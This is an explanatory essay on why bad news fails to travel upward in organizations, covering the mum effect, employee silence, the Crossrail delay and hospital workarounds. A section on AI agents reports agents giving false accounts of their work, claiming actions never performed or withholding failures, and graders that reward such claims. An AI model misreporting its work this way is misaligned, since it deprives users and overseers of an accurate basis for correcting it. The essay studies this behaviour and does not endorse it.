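# Organizational Silence and the Normalization of Deviance: Why Bad News Fails to Travel Upward, Among People and AI Agents

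## The steps between noticing a problem and a superior acting on it

Upward reporting means telling someone with authority over a piece of work how it stands, including any problems. Organizations depend on it because the people who decide about money, dates and safety seldom see the problems themselves. It often fails, and the two best-known ways are organizational silence and normalization of deviance. Organizational silence occurs when concerns are withheld so widely that the silence characterizes the organization more than any individual in it. Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept repeated departures from what it expected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term while studying the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks, now report upward too, and they sometimes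 give accounts of their work that the facts do not support.

The delay to London's Elizabeth line is an ordinary example. Crossrail, the company building the line, planned to open the central section in December 2018. Its two public sponsors, Transport for London and the national Department for Transport, had hired the engineering firm Jacobs to check progress independently. On 1 March 2018 Jacobs wrote that the schedule contained "virtually no float" (spare time) and that there was a high risk of missing the dates for trial running and opening. On 26 March the weekly briefing to the Mayor of London described the opening as "on target", though it added that the project still needed to improve. Crossrail announced a delay on 31 August, and by early 2019 it could not name an opening date. *Derailed* (2019), the report of an inquiry by the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, sets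 these documents side by side, month by month.

### Five steps

Between a fault and a decision about it, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices an anomaly, an observation that departs from what the design, plan or rule predicted.
2. That person judges it worth reporting.
3. The person decides to tell.
4. The message passes through whatever levels separate the teller from the person with authority.
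5. The recipient treats the message as a reason to act.

Crossrail had trouble at nearly all of these steps. Many people noticed individual delays, but the London Assembly concluded that executives never properly assessed the combined effect of late stations and late signal testing. Mark Wild, a later chief executive, told the inquiry that the management team had not understood the risk it was carrying. Judging whether the delays mattered also went wrong, though less obviously. Board minutes from May 2018 record that contractors had missed milestones, but observe that many of the misses did not affect the master handover schedule. Seen this way, the misses called for attention but gave no reason to doubt the planned December opening.

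Jacobs reported the risk repeatedly from January onward, and some staff at Crossrail and TfL also tried to warn of it. The warnings' path to the Mayor is unusually well documented because the emails survive. Staff at the two bodies passed each weekly briefing back and forth for several days before TfL's commissioner, Mike Brown, approved it. In one February draft, Brown deleted text about limited float and ambitious timelines, and elsewhere he deleted a mention of a risk to the testing schedule. TfL denied watering down the information, according to Railnews' *Report says Crossrail warnings were ‘watered down’* (2019).

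The sponsors also received Jacobs's assessments directly, so editing cannot fully explain their inaction. In January the Department for Transport asked when the sponsors should begin to consider contingency options, and minutes of their joint board for 22 March show the department remarking on the "starkness" of what Jacobs had written. In late June the sponsors agreed to discuss whether they needed any contingency options. Their explanation was that Crossrail was responsible for delivery and that their own light-touch role made the risks hard to understand. Such inaction is apparently common. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a management article, lists among its "inconvenient truths" that senior executives often ignore bad news when employees do report it.

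A problem must get through every step, so the chances of failure compound. If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, a problem would lead to action about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Two extra levels of management would lower that to about 48% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can make matters worse, because someone who has watched a superior dismiss one warning has less reason to bring the next.

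### Withholding, acceptance and distortion

Very different failures look the same to a superior, who receives a reassuring report in each case. A subordinate may recognize a problem and withhold it. Or the subordinate may have seen the anomaly so often that it no longer seems noteworthy, as happened with damage to the shuttle's seals before Challenger and with foam striking the shuttle before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Or the subordinate may have reported the problem fully, but the report's content was lost or changed on the way up.

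One way to tell withholding, normalization and distortion apart is to imagine the Mayor telephoning a site engineer in March 2018 to ask whether the line would open on time. An engineer who was withholding would know that it probably wouldn't, and might say so if promised protection. An engineer for whom missed milestones had become routine would answer "yes" in good faith, and a promise of protection would not change the answer. If the engineer's warning had been distorted on its way up, the call would be puzzling, because the engineer had sent the warning weeks earlier.

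Written records allow a rougher version of the same test. If people expressed worry in private emails while the official report was cheerful, that suggests withholding. If private and official accounts agree and are both wrong, that suggests acceptance or simple ignorance. If a draft differs from the version that superiors received, that suggests distortion. The Crossrail evidence is strongest on distortion and much weaker on what the executives believed. The London Assembly mostly describes people so committed to the date that they thought they could meet it when they could not, but it also faults them for failing to encourage escalation, the passing of a problem to someone with more authority. Two former chief executives defended their optimism as necessary to keep the workforce motivated. They could have said this whether they believed in the December date or only thought it useful to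 sound as if they did.

### The principal sees the report

Economists would call the Mayor a principal, meaning a person or body for whom someone else, the agent, acts. The principal cannot watch all of the agent's work, and the two may want different things. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes two things the principal cannot see. Hidden information is what the agent already knows about itself before taking the job, such as how competent it is. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the one it gets.

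Their example is set in a gold mine, where the owner cannot see whether a worker tries hard. Trying hard raises the chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, rather than $500, from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to try hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, a worker who tries hard earns about $33 more on average than one who does not. In the example, that is enough to make the worker try hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

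This remedy works because the owner can see the gold. If the owner saw only the worker's note saying how much gold there was, the bonus would reward the worker for reporting gold rather than for finding it. Much upward reporting has this problem, at least until late in a project. Crossrail's long-term incentive plan for executives counted the opening of each stage of the line as a milestone for 2018–19. Anyone can see whether a railway has opened, and the company withheld the payments when the central section did not open. In the years before an opening, however, the sponsors relied heavily on the executives' own account of progress. The same relation recurs further up the hierarchy. TfL's commissioner received reports as a principal to Crossrail and gave them as an agent to the Mayor.

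A truthful agent that wants exactly what the principal wants can still leave the wrong things out of a report, because the report is far shorter than the work. Rauba and colleagues hold that unequal knowledge does no harm by itself, since agents whose incentives match the principal's will report truthfully, but this seems too strong for reporting.

### How an AI agent works and reports

An AI agent relates to the person who gives it a task as a subordinate does to a superior. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so the software around it carries out the actions it requests and returns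 the results.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a small job in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. The model requests a command that runs the tests, and the software returns three failures. The model then requests the relevant files, edits the code, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The job ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." A larger job can involve dozens of actions before that last message.

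An AI agent's work produces a transcript, an outcome and a final report, which may not agree. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did and the results it got back. The outcome is the state of the world at the end, and the final report is what the user normally reads. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome in that case is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

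The model can draw only on its context, the text currently available to it: instructions, files, and earlier actions and their results. When a long job approaches the context's size limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An error message from the first hour could be lost too, although a complete copy of the session remains on the user's disk. A new session starts without the old conversation, and the agent's memory of earlier sessions consists of notes it saved to a file. Only the opening portion of that file loads automatically.

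An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, which works in a separate context and might read dozens of files. Anthropic explains that the subagent's intermediate steps stay in that context and only its final message returns to the main agent. This is sensible, since the main agent's context would otherwise fill up, but it also creates a hierarchy in which the person at the top reads a summary written partly from other summaries.

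Before a model reaches users, and after it has learned from text, developers train it by having it attempt many tasks. A grader scores the attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviors that scored well more likely. The score is called the reward. What the grader examines therefore affects which behaviors the model learns. Anthropic's guide describes graders for testing that check the outcome, for instance by running the code or querying the database, and others that read the transcript. The same kinds of grader can supply rewards in training. A grader that read only the final message would give a false "booked" the same score as a true one.

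Users have the same problem as the grader and less time to spend on it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had handled a task in ways their users did not expect. In 679 of the 6,623 failures they extracted, an agent reported actions it had not performed. One user had asked for changes to 15 files and later found that the agent had not properly updated one of them, despite its report. This share is a poor guide to how often agents misreport their work, because people post about what annoys them. The team also asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 categories). A user who wants to know what an agent did must either rely on its report or read through the record, which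 is long and poorly organized for the purpose.

Few people seem to look closely at each step an AI agent asks them to approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless. But when Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into a coding session with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% did. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has replaced most manual approvals by default on several of the company's plans. The check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, not for false statements in an agent's final report.

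Users still supervise Claude Code, rejecting 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of newcomers, but also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only for problems they can see.

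### What a mechanism needs

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) uses the term "agentic upward deception" for AI agents withholding failures or claiming operations they never carried out, and links this behavior to older research on how employees mislead their superiors. However, similar reports can have different causes, and researchers who explain human reporting failures make quite different assumptions about the person reporting.

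Some explanations for why bad news doesn't reach a superior depend on a feeling, such as the discomfort of disappointing someone. Others depend on a penalty, such as a lost promotion for an engineer or a lower reward in training for a model. Normalization depends on precedent, either earlier anomalies that caused no harm or a record of decisions to accept them. Some information may also be lost simply because a report is too short to include what the reader would have wanted to know.

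Each mechanism may need a feeling, a penalty, a precedent or merely a narrow channel. Experiments can sometimes show which by removing one condition and checking whether the failure persists. If people soften bad news even when nobody can punish them for it, fear of punishment is not the whole cause. If a subagent with nothing to gain still leaves the one failed test out of its summary, the narrow channel may be enough to explain the omission.

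## The mum effect: why people delay or soften bad news

People pass on bad news less readily, less fully or later than good news. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this tendency the mum effect in 1970, after "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". They found it among strangers in a laboratory, where no boss was present and people had nothing obvious to lose. So one possible reason a subordinate might keep quiet about a problem is that telling may be unpleasant even when it is safe.

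### Glenn Lester's phone call

*The MUM Effect*, The Decision Lab's short history of the research, describes an experiment by Rosen and Tesser whose participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While one experimenter guided a participant through the task, a second came in with a message for Glenn Lester, another participant who had not yet arrived. The message was that Lester should call home immediately because there was very good news for him or, in other sessions, very bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, who soon walked in. He was actually working for the researchers, who wanted to know how much of the message participants would pass on, and how soon. If a participant mentioned the call but not the kind of news, Lester asked whether they knew anything else about it.

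In *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) report that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him it was good, but only 26% told him when it was bad, even after he asked. Nine participants in the good-news version gave the full message as soon as he appeared, compared with two in the bad-news version. Yet in a questionnaire, the two groups said they felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

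So Lester usually got a message, but often without the most important part. Similarly, a superior who receives a vague report may not realize that the subordinate knew more. The participants may have been trying to be considerate, though. They knew only that the news was very bad, and telling Lester that much might have frightened him without helping. They may also have thought that his family should tell him. Neither reason applies to someone reporting a fault in a machine.

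In a 1972 experiment by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee, each participant sat in a waiting room with two people who were working with the researchers, one of whom was expecting a call with news. The two left, the call came, and one of them returned. When the bystander returned, 85% of participants said that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the call returned, all participants passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. Participants were more willing to share bad news with a bystander than with the person who needed it, which simple discretion doesn't explain well. In an organization, the same tendency could mean that colleagues all know about a problem while nobody tells the manager responsible for it.

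Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes a 1971 field study by Tesser, Rosen and Tesser at an agency for aid to disabled people. Workers there took longer to tell applicants that they had been refused aid than that they had been granted it. The delay may not reflect reluctance, because a refusal might take longer to justify.

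O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left apparently lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for the addressee, of high or low importance. People returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. This pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. The finders did not know the addressee and could stay anonymous, so fear of consequences seems unlikely to explain the difference.

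### Private discomfort or public display

In a 1975 review, Tesser and Rosen listed several possible motives for keeping mum. Messengers may feel guilty about bringing the news, or fear that the recipient will think badly of them. They may not want to upset the recipient, or to adopt the somber mood the occasion demands. They may prefer to say what they think the recipient wants to hear, or be unsure whether it is their place to speak.

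Later researchers have mostly argued over whether messengers feel real discomfort or only want to avoid looking heartless. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, points out that this argument combines two questions: whether the reluctance is private or for an audience, and whether the messenger is thinking of themselves or of the recipient. For instance, guilt and pity are both private, but only pity is about the recipient.

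In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate to give bad news because it is painful or because someone is watching. Participants told a test-taker, who was secretly working with the researchers, the result of what seemed to be an intelligence test. Some believed the test-taker could see them, and others believed the test-taker could not. If pain caused the hesitation, people should have been slow to report a failure whether or not they were visible. But the participants who reported a failure while visible took longest, and the other three groups, including those who reported a failure unseen, did not differ significantly from one another. Bond and Anderson concluded that the hesitation was a public display to avoid seeming callous.

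Dibble had doubts because the participants were strangers, who have little reason to care about each other's feelings, and because a messenger who cannot see the recipient is less likely to notice their distress. The second reason is weaker if the setup hid only the messenger. Some evidence also counted against the self-presentation account. If messengers fear making a bad impression, they should fear it most with attractive people, yet a 1973 experiment by Rosen and others found that messengers told attractive recipients more bad news.

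Dibble therefore compared friends with strangers, using 165 pairs of women. One woman in each pair took a "social perception test", which supposedly measured skill at reading nonverbal signals, and her partner had to tell her the score. The experimenter had swapped the real answer sheet for one showing 17 or 6 correct answers out of 20. A messenger worried about her own image should speak sooner to a friend, who already knows her, whereas one worried about the other woman's feelings should speak sooner to a stranger. Messengers did take longer to begin when the score was low, but Dibble found no detectable difference between friends and strangers. Perhaps both motives influenced the messengers and their effects cancelled out.

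The videotapes of these conversations show that messengers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They delivered the bad news, but with a reason not to believe it. An engineer who reports a failed test and adds that the test rig has been unreliable may be telling the truth, but it would help to know whether the engineer also mentions the rig's reliability when a test passes.

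In *Breaking Good and Bad News*, Dibble and Levine (2010) had 114 participants report a high, medium or low score to a stranger. They included the medium score because comparing only good and bad news cannot show whether people hold back the bad or rush to share the good. Both the delay and the reluctance participants reported rose steadily as the score fell, which suggests that people are eager to share good news as well as reluctant to share bad. Both tendencies would mislead a superior in the same direction, since at any given moment more of the good news than of the bad would have arrived.

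Dibble returned to the question of motive in a 2017 experiment that asked 360 students to imagine having glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. The friend then asked, in person, by text message or by email, whether they knew the result. Dibble analyzed the 309 students who correctly remembered how the friend had made contact. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The channel made no detectable difference, although Dibble reasoned that people who hesitate for show should hesitate most when asked face to face. Fear of distressing the friend was the strongest predictor of reluctance, with a standardized coefficient of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for fear of blame. Fear of making a bad impression was not a significant predictor.

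This is weaker evidence against Bond and Anderson than it looks. A friend who asks by email still knows who is answering and can still think them heartless, so every channel had an audience. The students were also only imagining the scene. Dibble suggests that the studies may disagree partly because Bond and Anderson timed what people did, while the 2017 experiment asked what they felt. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about half of the variation in the students' reluctance, but only about a tenth in how likely they said they were to tell. People may feel the discomfort privately and act on it more or less depending on who is watching.

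More recent evidence on a related question favors concern for the recipient as the explanation. *Responses to Outcome Disclosure* (Prinsloo, Scopelliti and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 8,229 people on what people reveal about their own successes and failures after hearing about someone else's. People were least likely to mention a success to someone who had just failed, and those who did often added an apology or consolation. So people will withhold good news too if it would hurt the listener. The reasons they gave had more to do with the other person's emotions than with their own image. Those reasons are a little suspect, because someone worried about seeming callous has a motive to give the kinder one.

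The two explanations may be compatible. *Social Preferences, Trust, and Communication when the Truth Hurts* (Gehle and von Siemens, 2024) models a speaker who may learn that something is wrong. Telling the listener hurts them but helps them make a better decision, which benefits both people. The listener then decides whether to entrust the speaker with some money. Selfish speakers would keep it all, while compassionate ones dislike being better off than the listener. If the speaker ends up with *y* and the listener with *x*, a compassionate speaker's utility is *y* − β·max(*y* − *x*, 0), where β is between one-half and one. Because β is above one-half, this speaker prefers sharing the money equally to keeping it all. The listener cannot tell which kind of speaker they face.

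Under some conditions the model has an equilibrium in which nobody ever reveals bad news. The listener would take bad news as a sign that the speaker is selfish, so even selfish speakers keep quiet to be trusted. The listener then learns nothing from silence. Suppose things are fine 80% of the time, and when they are not, the speaker finds out three times in four. If speakers always reported bad news, a listener who heard none could be about 94% confident that things were fine (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25)). If speakers never report it, the listener's confidence stays at 80%.

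In this model, the speaker and listener want the same decision, but the news can still fail to get through because they also have a relationship to protect. The fear of being judged depends on compassion, or at least on a belief that compassionate people would have kept quiet. Candor and silence can both be stable over a wide range of conditions, so a group could settle into silence even when the truth would hurt only slightly. The model doesn't show how often real groups do this.

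### Telling a superior

Rosen and Tesser deliberately excluded much of what complicates bad news at work. Their participants had no established role in relation to Lester, no connection with his news, and no obvious reward or punishment to expect for telling him. A subordinate usually has all three. The bad news may well be about the subordinate's own work, which should make fear of blame matter more than it did in the exam scenario, where the messenger had no part in the friend's failure. But a conscientious subordinate also has a stronger reason to speak than Rosen and Tesser's participants did, because Lester would learn everything by calling home, whereas a superior may have no other way to find out.

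Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, judge that hierarchy "appears to intensify the mum effect". They cite studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors, and the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1950 argument that hierarchies restrain criticism from people of low status. The studies leave the motive unclear, because a subordinate could trim a report in the same way to spare the boss's feelings or to protect a promotion.

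Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, call the upward version the "hierarchical mum effect" and explain why rank might strengthen it. Employees expect criticism from a boss as part of the job they agreed to, but bosses seldom expect it from employees, so it does more damage to their public image. A subordinate therefore has to protect the boss's image as well as their own image and job, and may stay silent or say something too vague to offend. This is plausible, but Bisel and colleagues offered it as a set of propositions for others to test.

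*A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* (Uysal and Oner-Ozkan, 2007) comes closest to a direct test, with two scenario studies that varied how much the messenger's own outcomes depended on the recipient. Among 275 university students, those who depended heavily on the recipient said they were more likely to pass on good news, and less likely to pass on bad news, than those who depended on the recipient less. A wish to win the recipient's favor helped to explain the difference. A follow-up with 74 participants again found that people were more willing to pass on good news than bad, but it found no added effect of dependence. A sample that small could easily miss a real effect, so it remains uncertain whether dependence matters as much as one would expect. Workplace research has its own limits. *Can we talk?* (2021) studied the hierarchical mum effect by surveying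 employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks, and such surveys depend on people's accounts of their own silence.

Superiors are also reluctant to give bad news, so fear of someone more powerful cannot be the whole explanation. Yariv (2006), in *Mum effect*, interviewed about 40 elementary school principals about poorly performing teachers, and half had at first preferred to ignore the problem.

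People may be less reluctant to deliver bad news when they have a clear duty to do so. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who received decisions on budget requests and were explicitly instructed to pass them on to the supervisors below them. The students chose to deliver bad news in person significantly more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to put refusals in a memo. When the refusal concerned pay raises, they preferred a meeting by two to one. This was role-play, and the managers were telling subordinates rather than superiors, but the result suggests that some of the reluctance in other experiments came from doubt about whose job it was to speak.

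Even people who accept the duty to give bad news may soften it. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* surveyed clinicians who assess trainees. Among those who had recently given negative assessments, 18 of 22 said they had emphasized positives to make the trainee feel better. Only 4 of 23 admitted leaving out some of the negative information. If these answers are accurate, most of the trainees received all the negative information, but the emphasis on positives made its seriousness easier to miss.

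The basic effect has held up fairly well. Dibble put its typical size at a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40, which is moderate for social psychology, and the later experiments with students found it again. In 2017 Dibble called for a meta-analysis, which would pool the results of all the studies, to compare what messengers feel with what they do, but no one appears to have done one. The evidence that people hesitate to give bad news is much stronger than the evidence on how much rank increases that hesitation.

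The mum effect occurs only if the messenger recognizes that the news is bad for the recipient, which is why participants spoke freely to the bystander in the waiting room. The messenger must also care about the recipient's distress or about seeming uncaring. They need not have caused the problem or expect punishment and, judging by the lost postcards, they need not even meet the recipient. But an engineer who has come to see missed milestones as normal would not feel this reluctance, because they would not recognize the news as bad.

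## Why employees who know of a problem say nothing

Employees often know, or think they know, what happened to the last person who spoke up, unlike the strangers in the mum-effect experiments. Researchers use "voice" for speaking up at work about problems or improvements, and "employee silence" for withholding a concern from someone who could act on it. The definition of silence excludes people with nothing to report, but Knoll (2021) points out in *Silence in Organizations* that it includes people who agree aloud while privately disagreeing.

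### How silence spreads

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, try to explain why most people in an organization might keep quiet about the same problems, which individual timidity cannot easily account for. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they trace the silence to top managers' fear of negative feedback. Most people dislike criticism, but managers especially dislike it from subordinates, because they tend to think it less accurate than criticism from above and more threatening to their authority. Managers may also believe, though they seldom say so, that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy.

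These fears and beliefs affect how managers run the organization. Managers who think employees know little and mainly protect themselves see little point in consulting them, so they keep decisions at the top and rarely survey the staff. When someone objects to a planned change, managers assume the person feels threatened by it or has misunderstood it. When managers do want opinions, they ask people who are likely to agree with them.

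Employees work out together whether speaking up is safe and worthwhile. Suppose someone criticizes a policy and later misses an expected promotion. There may be another reason, but colleagues connect the two events. Soon people who never saw anyone punished believe that critics get punished. A few ignored suggestions can also convince people that management ignores all of them. Employees come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both, which may be more pessimistic than the facts justify.

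Neither managers nor employees can easily correct the situation. Employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what managers thought of them. Managers who hear no complaints may conclude that everyone agrees. Employees who never speak up don't find out whether their boss would have listened.

Morrison and Milliken assembled this model from other people's research and did not test it as a whole. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The survey suggests that many workplaces feel closed, but it does not show that managers' fears are the cause. Causation might also run the other way, since managers who hear only from a few aggrieved people could come to think that all employees are self-interested.

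Morrison and Milliken also expected more silence where top managers come from cultures with a strong respect for rank, since such managers may find criticism from below more threatening. A study of 33 countries, described in Morrison's later review of 158 papers, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2023), partly supports this. Employees in countries with more acceptance of hierarchy reported more silence out of resignation and consideration for others, but no more silence out of fear, so deference may keep people quiet without making them more afraid.

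### What employees expect to happen

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to those above them, which suggests that many kept quiet only about certain subjects. They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organization worked came next, at 35%, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness.

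The interviewees gave these reasons for keeping quiet, often more than one each:

| What they expected if they spoke | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job, a promotion or something similar | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

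Some also pointed to their circumstances, such as their own inexperience or low rank (32.5%), a hierarchical or unsupportive organization (30%), or a poor relationship with their supervisor (20%). The order of the reasons is not very reliable, because only three people separate the first from the fourth. Damage to reputation and relationships worried people at least as much as formal punishment did. One consultant worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family".

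Milliken and colleagues suggest that when someone is labeled a "troublemaker", colleagues trust them less and leave them out of discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person does the job less well, and eventually their career suffers even though nobody decided to punish them. A rule against retaliation would not easily prevent this. Good relationships can also discourage candor. Morrison's review reports that employees speak up more as they get closer to their managers but can speak up less when they become very close, perhaps because they then have more to lose.

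Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had become cautious after hearing what happened to others. An employee at a financial services firm heard that a colleague had raised a matter with the boss and got a dismissive answer, and decided that raising it again would only earn them a bad reputation. This fits Morrison and Milliken's account of how pessimism spreads, although 40 interviews cannot show how often it happens.

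We can infer little from the 85% figure about how often employees stay silent, since one occasion in their current job was enough to count. The researchers also told potential volunteers what the study was about, and people who had stayed silent about a problem may have been more likely to take part. On the other hand, the researchers thought MBA students would, if anything, understate their silence, because they like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

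### Fear and futility

An employee who expects punishment and an employee who expects no response may both say nothing. Knoll describes the first as being in a state of tension and the second in a state of despair. A simple calculation helps to separate them. Someone should speak if

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the superior will act, *B* is how much the employee values having the problem fixed, and *C* is the expected personal cost of speaking. The cost includes the time and effort of making the report as well as the risk of a bad reaction.

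An engineer might suspect that a supplier's part is faulty and value a fix at 100 points. The boss has ignored every recent report, so the engineer puts the chance of action at 1%, which makes the expected benefit of reporting 1 point. The engineer also sees a 20% chance of a reprisal that would do 40 points of harm, for an expected harm of 8 points, and writing a convincing report would take effort worth another 2. The expected downside of 10 points outweighs the benefit, so the engineer stays silent.

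Suppose the company introduces anonymous reporting and the engineer fully trusts it. The expected harm from speaking up falls from 10 to 2, but the expected benefit is still 1, so the engineer still says nothing. If the company had instead left the expected harm at 10 and persuaded the boss to act on one report in five, the expected benefit would have risen to 20, and the engineer would have spoken up.

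Fear can also keep an employee silent. Suppose the engineer's boss acts on half of all reports, but a reprisal would do 300 points of harm. The expected benefit of speaking is then 50 points and the expected loss is 62 (0.2 × 300 + 2), so the engineer says nothing. The engineer would speak if the company provided protection from reprisal.

Employees don't always reason this neatly. Milliken and colleagues noticed that their interviewees seemed to make roughly this calculation, but thought it neglected emotion. Frightened people more easily remember frightening examples, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking up. Some people also speak up when they expect nothing to come of it, because they feel obliged to or want their warning on record.

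A boss who ignores warnings may also resent them, and an employee with little power has reason to fear both reactions. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that Morrison, See and Pan linked silence to a sense of powerlessness in a laboratory experiment and two surveys. Morrison's review reports that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. A junior engineer may therefore be right to expect a weaker response than a senior colleague would get to the same report.

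Increasing voice does not necessarily reduce silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled the results of 162 papers and found a correlation of only −0.15 between the two. An employee either raises a particular concern at a given moment or withholds it, but over several months the same employee can do a lot of both. Someone who notices 20 problems, raises 12 and withholds 8 shows more voice and also more silence than a colleague who notices 4 and raises 2.

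Voice and silence also had different predictors. Sherf and colleagues compared perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, with psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate those who speak up. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, the figures were 11% and 85%. They propose that people speak up to achieve something and stay silent to avoid harm, and that separate motivational systems govern the two. A six-month panel study produced the same pattern, and voice and silence did not predict later perceptions of impact or safety in that study, which makes reverse causation less likely.

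These results don't fit the calculation well. If people stay quiet because speaking up seems futile, perceived impact should matter a good deal for silence. Perhaps people who gave up long ago no longer think of themselves as withholding anything, so they would score low on voice without scoring high on silence. The overall figures for voice may also understate how much psychological safety matters for reporting bad news, because they combine problems with suggestions. Morrison's earlier review, also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, notes that psychological safety is more closely related to raising problems than to making suggestions.

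### Rules nobody states

Employees may not calculate at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people hold without thinking much about them. They measured five:

- People who helped to create a process will take offense if others suggest changing it.
- You should not raise a problem unless you have solid data or a solution.
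- You make your boss look bad if you raise a problem in front of the boss's own superiors.
- You should not embarrass the boss in front of the group by raising something without warning.
- You will do better in your career by going along quietly.

Detert and Edmondson began with interviews at a large corporation, where people were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would clearly help the company. They then used a survey to examine whether the beliefs they had found there were more widespread. In two further studies, they developed questionnaire measures of the five beliefs and checked that these differed from measures of related attitudes. Adding the new measures to other known influences improved the prediction of silence, so the beliefs seem to be more than a reflection of having a bad boss.

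Someone who follows such a rule may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness". An engineer who says nothing in a meeting might sincerely explain that it was the wrong time to raise the problem. If the right time never comes, the problem goes unreported, just as it would if the engineer had been afraid.

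The rule about having data or a solution before speaking up seems particularly harmful, because the person who first notices an anomaly often cannot explain it, let alone fix it. The least understood problems may also be the ones that most need a superior's attention. The rule sounds like ordinary professionalism, and it probably prevents some poorly thought-out complaints.

These beliefs may also survive a change of boss. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a study of how teams come to share them, mentions the proposal that they originate in early socialization. If so, employees who learned long ago not to criticize a boss will still keep quiet under a new manager who welcomes criticism, and they won't find out that it is welcome until somebody speaks up.

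### Fixing a problem without reporting it

A problem can also stay hidden because employees are good at coping with it. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, about one every hour and a quarter. Most were small disruptions, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or an ordinary meal sent to a diabetic patient.

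The nurses dealt with 93% of the problems by doing only what let them continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of their responses called anyone's attention to the underlying problem, even by Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard, which did not require the nurse to investigate the cause. On one night shift, a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took some, including extra sets for colleagues. The patients got clean beds, but the people who supplied linen did not learn that the ward had run out, and the other unit now had less.

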